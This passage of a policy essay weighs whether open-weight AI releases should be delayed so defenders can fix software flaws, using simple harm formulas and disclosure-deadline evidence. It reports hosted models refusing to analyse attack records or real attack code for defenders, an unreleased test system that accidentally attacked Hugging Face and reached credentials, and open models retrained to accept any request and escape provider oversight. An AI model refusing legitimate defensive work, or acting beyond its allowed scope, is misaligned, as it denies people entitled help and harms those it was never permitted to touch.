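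Lambert's argument is weakest where it compares GLM-5.3 in August with Mythos in April. GLM-5.3 arrived after software makers had spent nearly five months fixing flaws. An attacker with Mythos in early April would have faced a Firefox with hundreds more flaws, and software makers that had only just learned such a model was possible. The small amount of harm in September is therefore weak evidence about what would have happened in April.

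In a more alarming report from Anthropic, Fasano and colleagues conclude that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards "significantly increase the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors". The simple tricks that usually defeated those safeguards failed against the protected Claude models. Anthropic sells a competing product and benefits if people think open models are dangerous. However, the report cites support for its findings on ability from CAISI, which had called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking.

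Anthropic and Lambert disagree less than it might seem, because Fasano and colleagues measured what attackers could do with GLM-5.3, while Lambert looked for publicly visible attacks. A model can greatly increase criminals' abilities several months before the results become public.

Joshua Saxe, a security researcher, thinks the debate over Mythos was about the wrong model. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, published shortly after GLM-5.2 came out in June, he argued that closed models had held criminals back mainly through surveillance. A criminal could open fake accounts and talk a closed model into helping, but the company kept records that would show the criminal's methods and targets if investigators later found the account. GLM-5.2 removed the risk of leaving such records, because a criminal could run it privately on eight data-centre chips and train it to accept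 any request.

Saxe also thinks AI can help criminals in ways other than finding unknown flaws. An agent can spread through a network after a break-in, write small programs for a particular job, or keep up a romance scam for weeks, writing fluently in the local language. He expected criminals to start selling access to open models, much as they already sell malware and stolen passwords. Meanwhile, the US government had restricted Mythos, which ran on closely watched servers and could have helped defenders. Saxe would give defenders the best models quickly, even if some attackers got access too.

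If he is right, the head start was shorter than Anthropic's account suggests. Partners also used it to address only part of the problem, since repairing Firefox doesn't protect someone sending money to a scammer. But his argument shows only what criminals could gain from GLM-5.2, not how many used it. GLM-5.2 was also far weaker than the best closed models at writing exploits, so the later date still matters for attacks that depend on unknown flaws.

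### Why little visible harm fits two stories

One explanation for the limited visible harm is that the head start worked and defenders fixed the most useful flaws in time. Another is that the danger was smaller than people feared from the beginning. Suppose attackers with a capable model make $N$ serious attempts, a fraction $q$ of them find a flaw that still works, and a fraction $h$ of those lead to major harm. The expected number of major incidents is

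$$H = Nqh.$$

If 1,000 attempts in September led to two major incidents, that count alone wouldn't show whether the head start had worked or people had overestimated the danger. If the head start worked, $q$ might have fallen from 20% in April to 2% in September. With $h$ at 10%, the repairs would have cut the number of major incidents from 20 to two. If people overestimated the danger, $q$ might have stayed at 20% and $h$ might have been 1% all along, giving two major incidents in either month. The total would also be low if $N$ were still small because attackers were learning to use the model, in which case the harm would come later.

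PHP's experience is slight evidence that people overestimated the danger. Its two flaws remained unpatched for about eight weeks after Z.ai published the GLM-5.3 weights, so the head start had not protected PHP at all. Yet no attacks came to light until the flaws' existence leaked. This is only one case, and GLM-5.3 may not have been good enough to find what stronger closed models found. A spy who did find the flaws would also have had good reason to use them quietly.

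A better test would be to run GLM-5.3 against the versions of browsers, operating systems and servers that people used on 7 April, then against the versions from the day Z.ai published the weights, with the same budget for each. The repairs made a real difference if the model broke into far more of the April versions, but not if it did about equally well against both. The researchers would have to block internet access and check that the model hadn't learned about the April flaws from fixes published before its training ended. Judging by what Epoch spent on Firefox, a government could afford to test dozens of products.

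That experiment would measure $q$. To estimate $h$ and $N$, investigators would need records from real attacks, including which model the attacker used, whether the victim had installed the available fixes, and when the attacker learned of the flaw. Hosting companies and police forces have some of this information. If most victims had ignored a fix that was available before August, the software makers used the head start well but their customers didn't. If attackers mostly got in through flaws that nobody had found by August, more time or wider access might have helped.

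Researchers could also compare products whose makers had early access with products whose makers didn't. If successful attacks fell only in the first group, that would suggest early access helped. But Glasswing's partners make some of the most popular software in the world, which attracts more attackers and has more people defending it, so researchers would have to compare how attacks on each product changed over time, not just count them.

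## When is a delay worth its cost?

A delay is worthwhile if the work people finish during it prevents more harm than the waiting causes. Nobody has measured either quantity for an open-weight model. We can still use a simple formula to see which facts matter most and to compare the objections to delay on a common scale.

### A formula for what waiting saves

The formula is an illustration with invented inputs. Suppose that publishing a model's weights today would lead to harm $H$, and that the harm is proportional to the defensive work still unfinished on the day of release. Defenders working at full pace halve the unfinished work every $\tau$ months. In practice they may manage only a fraction $q$ of that pace, because they lack money, staff or access to the model. If the developer waits $d$ months, the later harm is

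$$H\cdot 2^{-qd/\tau}.$$

| Share of the harm removed | Two-week delay | Six-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| Halving time 3 months, full pace | 11% | 75% |
| Halving time 3 months, half pace | 6% | 50% |
| Halving time 24 months, full pace | 1.4% | 16% |
| Halving time 24 months, half pace | 0.7% | 8% |

A halving time of three months might suit software that updates itself, while 24 months would be quick for a hospital's scanners. If $q$ is zero, the delay only postpones the harm. The effective delay ends once a rival publishes a comparable model, because waiting longer prevents no further harm.

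The formula assumes all work is useful as soon as it is done. This is roughly true of software updates, since each one protects another machine. But a vaccine factory protects nobody until it opens, so the formula overstates how much a short delay helps with large projects.

Now let each month of waiting cost $c$, in the same units as the harm. The net gain from a delay is

$$H\left(1-2^{-qd/\tau}\right)-cd.$$

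The first days of waiting save the most, so if they don't pay for themselves, no delay does. They pay only if

$$\frac{H}{c} > \frac{\tau}{q\ln 2} \approx 1.44\,\frac{\tau}{q}.$$

If defenders work at full pace, a delay is worth its cost only if the harm exceeds the cost of waiting about 4.3 months when the halving time is three months, or about 35 months when the halving time is 24 months.

Suppose the harm equals 20 months of waiting costs and defensive work at full pace halves it every three months. The best delay is then 6.6 months, for a net gain worth about nine months of waiting costs. At half pace, the best delay is slightly longer, at 7.3 months, but the gain falls to about four months of waiting costs. At a quarter of full pace, the best delay is 2.5 months and the gain almost disappears. If the harm takes 24 months to halve, no delay is worthwhile. If it were also five times as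 large, the best delay would be about three years, which is longer than rivals are likely to allow.

The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, uses a similar calculation to study how fast a leading company should develop AI that people might lose control of. In Gan's example, the final model is about 57 times as dangerous as the regulator will permit, so safety research has to halve the danger 5.8 times. That takes at least 17 months, even if the company devotes all its computing power to safety. Gan's main point, which also applies to open weights, is that extra time helps only if people use it for work that increases protection, and a regulator has to choose a rule before knowing how productive that work will be. The example's inputs are also guesses, because Gan bases them on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

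### What a month of waiting costs

People can keep using the open models already published, so a delay deprives them only of the new model's advantages over the best earlier one. In August, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 tied on a general index, but GLM-5.3 solved almost three times as many exploit-writing tasks. Ordinary users therefore lost little by waiting two weeks for GLM-5.3, and the wait withheld an ability of particular interest to attackers. A new model that is much better at translation but no better at hacking would be a poor candidate for delay.

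Delay can harm people who never use the new model. Advocates of open weights worry that it leaves customers dependent on a few closed suppliers. SecureWorld's *The AI Industry Just Picked a Side* (2026) gives the example of the June shutdown of Mythos 5 and Fable 5, when companies that had built their work around those models lost them for 15 days without notice. An open model on their own machines would have kept running, though they would have had to secure and update it themselves. If the next open model is delayed, companies can still run an open model themselves, but it will be an older one.

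A standing policy of delay would do more harm than a single delay. Suppose every open developer held back every new model for six months, increasing their lag behind closed models from five months to 11. If the length of task that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, as Mozilla estimated, closed models could then handle tasks four times as long as open ones could, instead of a little under twice as long. Open users would remain further behind for as long as the policy lasted, even though each model was eventually released. Closed developers could use that lead to win customers and raise prices, which is a good reason to delay only models with a specific dangerous ability.

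Delays do more harm when release dates are uncertain. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* argues that developers choose Chinese models partly because American companies publish weights irregularly, so nobody can plan around future releases. It proposes giving American AI companies protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats. In return, they would publish capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, after each model had passed an independent risk evaluation. This schedule could include time for defenders to prepare. Customers who know in January that a model will arrive in July can plan for the wait, which disrupts them less than a surprise postponement in June.

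Saxe (2026) worries more about who supplies the models. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, he imagines that 80% of AI use in liberal democracies runs on models under the Chinese government's indirect control, and that those models execute commands on the servers society depends on. He thinks this danger far outweighs the help that stronger American open models would give attackers, though he estimates neither. This is a strong argument against a delay that binds only American developers. It does not apply to a delay by Chinese developers such as Z.ai or Moonshot, which would give American developers time to win users.

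### Does anyone prepare without pressure?

If people put off preparing until someone forces them to, $q$ is low and a delay mostly wastes time. The best evidence comes from software makers, because security researchers have been setting them deadlines for years. A researcher who finds a flaw usually tells only the maker at first, then publishes the details after a fixed period. Like delaying the release of model weights, this is meant to keep something dangerous private while people fix what it threatens.

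Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, modelled a public body that chooses this protected period and a maker that decides when to release its fix. The maker bears only part of its customers' losses, so it tends to release the fix later than is best for society, but a shorter period can make it act sooner. Arora and Telang, with Krishnan and Yang, also studied real flaws from the early 2000s and found that publishing a flaw made its maker nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment.

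Google's Project Zero, which looks for serious flaws in widely used software, used to give software makers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing its details, plus another 14 if a fix was nearly ready. Schoen (2022) examined 346 fixed flaws that the team reported between 2019 and 2021. Makers fixed 294 of them within 90 days, 34 in the extra 14 days and 18 later. The average time to fix a flaw fell from 67 days for those reported in 2019 to 52 days for those reported in 2021.

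Those figures suggest that makers hurried to meet the deadline. Fixes took 61 days on average overall. If they had arrived at a constant rate with that average, about 18% would have come after day 104, but only 5% did. This is weak evidence, because repair times might bunch together even without a deadline, and Schoen had no comparison group. He also warns that makers may handle Project Zero's reports faster than other reports, since they trust the team and know it will publish.

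The same data show how people can waste a protected period. For 75 flaws in open-source browsers, browser makers took an average of nine days to add a fix to their public code and another 37 days to release it to users. A 90-day deadline was easily long enough to allow that wait.

In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) announced that Project Zero will shorten its disclosure period to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028. She explains that AI has made attackers more likely to find the same flaw during the wait. From January 2027, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the company's period from 90 days to 30 for severe flaws and 45 for others, for much the same reason. A model that a rival can match is like a flaw that someone else can rediscover, because in both cases secrecy protects people for less time than the announced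 period.

Makers told Project Zero that too much pressure could backfire. Some might give up on a deadline they couldn't meet, and others might fix the flaws Project Zero reported before more severe ones that had no deadline. This is why Silvanovich is introducing the change gradually. Deadlines seem to help most when people find them hard but believe they can meet them.

A release date for open weights would be a weaker deadline than the ones Project Zero sets. Project Zero tells a particular company about a particular flaw and shows that it matters. A hospital that hears a capable model will be public in June learns very little about what to do by then, and may assume that its suppliers are dealing with it. The date would create more pressure if the developer also gave software makers a list of the flaws its model had found.

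Software developers can prepare seriously for a threat before it is in circulation. Mozilla fixed 423 flaws in a month when no open model could write comparable attacks, because a closed model had shown its engineers the flaws in their own code. Some people doubt that anyone prepares this early, and politics offers them some support. American senators introduced their bill on fabricated sexual images 22 months after Stable Diffusion's release, and the Five Eyes' warning in June 2026 did not end the infighting in Washington.

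$q$ may be close to one for a browser maker and close to zero for a legislature. Suppose half the possible harm depends on defenders who work at full pace and halve what remains of their share every three months, and the other half depends on people who do nothing until the weights are public. A six-month delay then removes 37.5% of the harm, and no delay can remove more than half. Getting the second group to start work before the release would reduce harm more than lengthening the delay.

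### Defenders without the newest open model

Delaying an open release can slow down defenders who rely on open models. In July 2026, OpenAI researchers who were testing an unreleased system accidentally let it attack Hugging Face, the company that hosts most open-weight models. The system carried out tens of thousands of automated actions and reached some datasets and credentials. Hugging Face asked a commercially hosted model to analyse its records of the attack, but the model refused for safety reasons. The company then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also meant it didn't have to send the stolen credentials and other sensitive data to an outside provider. In *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, treats the incident as a clear example of open models making defence easier.

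Other defenders have had similar trouble. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told SecureWorld that he still uses Claude Opus 4.6 because newer models increasingly refuse to process real attack code. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, two of the largest security companies, signed the July letter against restrictions on open weights.

The Hugging Face case is a strong argument against withdrawing existing open models, but a weaker one against delaying new ones. Z.ai had published GLM-5.2 about a month earlier, so holding back its successor would have changed nothing. Hugging Face needed a model that would cooperate, not necessarily the newest one. But if Z.ai had held back GLM-5.2 for six months, Hugging Face would have had to use something older and probably worse. The attack came from a closed developer's unreleased model, so no delay in publishing weights would have prevented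 it.

Closed developers can reduce this drawback by loosening safeguards for users they have vetted. Anthropic runs a verification programme that does this for security professionals, including those who maintain open-source software. Defenders would have to join such a programme in advance, since a company under attack can't wait days for approval. Some defenders will never qualify, and others can't legally send their data to an outside supplier.

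Saxe thinks wide access would favour defenders because there are far more of them than attackers, they have more computing power, and they can check software before releasing it. He argues that they also have more to gain, because a skilled and well-funded team can already break into any organisation without AI. He wants defenders to get the best closed models quickly, which is compatible with delaying open weights. This early access would make a delay more useful by letting more people work on defence before the weights come out.

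Under the formula, the benefit of a delay depends heavily on defenders' access to the model. With a three-month halving time, a six-month delay removes 75% of the harm if defenders work at full pace. If so few of them have the model that they manage only a quarter of that pace, the delay removes 29%, the same as six weeks at full pace. Access alone isn't enough, because using the newest models to defend against older ones still takes preparation. A reader of Toner's essay made this point with the phrase "automation isn't automatic", which Toner liked.

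### When new abilities arrive before old ones are absorbed

So far the formula has covered one dangerous ability at a time. Suppose instead that an open model with a new dangerous ability appears every $T$ months, and each adds $H$ to the harm that society is exposed to. If defenders keep reducing all of it at the same proportional rate, the exposure just after each release eventually settles at

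$$\frac{H}{1-2^{-qT/\tau}}.$$

If releases come every six months and defenders work at full pace, this is 1.3 times $H$ for a halving time of three months and 6.3 times $H$ for one of 24 months. With the longer halving time, defenders are still dealing with several earlier abilities when each new one arrives.

A standing six-month delay gives defenders a head start on every new ability. It cuts exposure by the same amount for fast and slow defences, from 1.3 to 0.3 times $H$ and from 6.3 to 5.3 times $H$ respectively, but the slow defenders remain badly exposed. Delaying a single model once helps the slow defenders even less, because the effect fades while new abilities keep coming.

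This calculation overstates the benefit of delay, since it assumes that defending against one ability never takes people away from defending against another. If a hospital splits the time of its two security engineers evenly among four abilities, it makes only a quarter of the progress on each, and $q$ falls as the list grows. Delay therefore helps less when there are more abilities to defend against, which is when people most want it. The best response is to favour defences that work against many abilities. For example, separating old equipment from the internet protects it against a flaw that this year's model can find and also against many that next year's will.

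### Economic models of slow adoption

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models how fast society should adopt a technology that raises growth but may lead to a disaster, after which some industries can't stop using it. In the model, people become more confident that no disaster is coming as time passes without one, so society should adopt the technology gradually, starting with the industries where it could do the least damage.

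In one numerical example, the initial chance of a disaster is 20%. If one is coming, it takes 20 years to arrive on average, and half the industries using the technology then can't switch back. Full adoption should ideally take about 40 years if the technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows 1.8 points faster. Faster growth calls for more caution because a more capable technology does more damage in a disaster. Companies that bear only part of the damage adopt the technology too early, and an open developer who loses users by waiting has a similar reason to publish too soon.

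Acemoglu and Lensman's assumptions fit open weights badly, so their results are weak support for long delays. Their planner decides which industries may use the technology, whereas anyone can use published weights for anything. The planner also has no rivals. Learning is very slow in their example, where six months without a disaster lowers the chance of one only from 20% to 19.6%. A delay of months is therefore worthwhile only if people build defences in that time, and the model leaves such work out. Acemoglu and Lensman do acknowledge that adoption could be faster if regulation or something else prevented misuse.

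They also assume that people learn about the dangers over time, whether or not anyone uses the technology. The economist Joshua Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this lab learning and compares it with learning by doing, where people discover a harm only through use. If society learns by doing and can reverse its decision, it should generally adopt sooner.

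Gans's model has two periods. Suppose full use brings a benefit of 1 in each period and, if the technology is harmful, causes damage of 4 in each period. Suppose also that the second period counts for 90% as much as the first. If society learns nothing from using the technology, it should adopt it only if the chance that it is harmful is below 25%. If full use in the first period reveals whether the technology is harmful and society can then stop, adoption is worthwhile up to a chance of about 39%. If society can't stop, it should adopt fully at once only when the chance is below about 15%. At 20%, it should start at roughly two-thirds of full use and expand later if no harm appears.

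Publishing weights is close to Gans's irreversible case, except that the developer can't limit how widely people use the weights once they are out. With a closed interface, the developer can limit use and later expand or stop it, so society can do much of its learning by doing before the weights are published. But a closed interface reveals little about what criminals do with a model they have retrained in private, and watching how people use weaker open models may be the only safe way to find out.

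### Fixed dates and open-ended conditions

A temporary delay can become permanent if nobody has decided what will end it. Z.ai set a release date for GLM-5.3 and released it within days of that date. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their models that are best at exploiting software, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes this as a permanent approach. Neither company has promised to lift the requirement once defenders have prepared.

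A delay with a fixed end date may end before defenders are ready, and one that ends only when a condition is met may never end, but a date is at least easy to check and hard to extend unnoticed. Li Gan describes a similar choice for AI development. If safety work goes badly, the delay can lengthen under a limit on risk, whereas the risk can grow under fixed dates. No rule can guarantee both low risk and a short delay unless safety work is productive enough.

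Security researchers have some practical experience with delaying publication. Project Zero used to negotiate with makers over whether they had really fixed a flaw and whether they deserved extra time before it was published. Silvanovich considers those negotiations unmanageable now that the team finds several flaws a week in software where it once found a few a year. Under the new policy, Project Zero publishes on the set day whether or not a fix exists, with a few exceptions. It has occasionally allowed more time for hardware flaws, such as the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown.

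An organisation that means to keep its deadlines can still end up extending them by making reasonable exceptions. Anthropic admits that it has not yet published some severe flaws it reported more than 90 days ago, which is past its own deadline, and it is giving those projects another 30 days. It will also agree to longer periods for software that is hard to update, such as the systems that run critical infrastructure.

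Policymakers could also let the limit change as they learn. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, study a regulator who doesn't know what a company has learned or how much it cares about harm to others. They show that the regulator gets the best guaranteed result by capping how quickly the company can expand a technology and revising that cap as evidence comes in. Among the rules with that guarantee, this adaptive speed limit is the only one the regulator never has a reason to abandon later. They say the result still holds if waiting gives people time to reduce the danger.

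Staged release resembles a speed limit only while the model is closed, because the developer can then widen access gradually. Once the weights are released, nobody can cap how fast people use them. Koh and Sanguanmoo also consider only one company, so their analysis leaves out the risk that a rival will release a model first.

A workable compromise would be a fixed date on which the developer publishes unless someone can justify an extension. Under the formula, with a three-month halving time and full pace, each month of delay removes about a fifth of the remaining harm. The first month therefore removes about 21% of the original harm, and the seventh removes about 5%. This suggests that an extension is worthwhile only while a fifth of the remaining harm outweighs the losses from waiting another month.

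Suppose a developer waits six months and the hospitals still aren't ready. If they have been replacing equipment steadily and have a lot left to do, the problem is a long halving time, and more time would help somewhat. If they have hardly started, $q$ is close to zero, and another six months would probably make little difference. An extension would then make sense only if something else changed, such as a government paying for the work or the developer giving the hospitals' suppliers access to the model.
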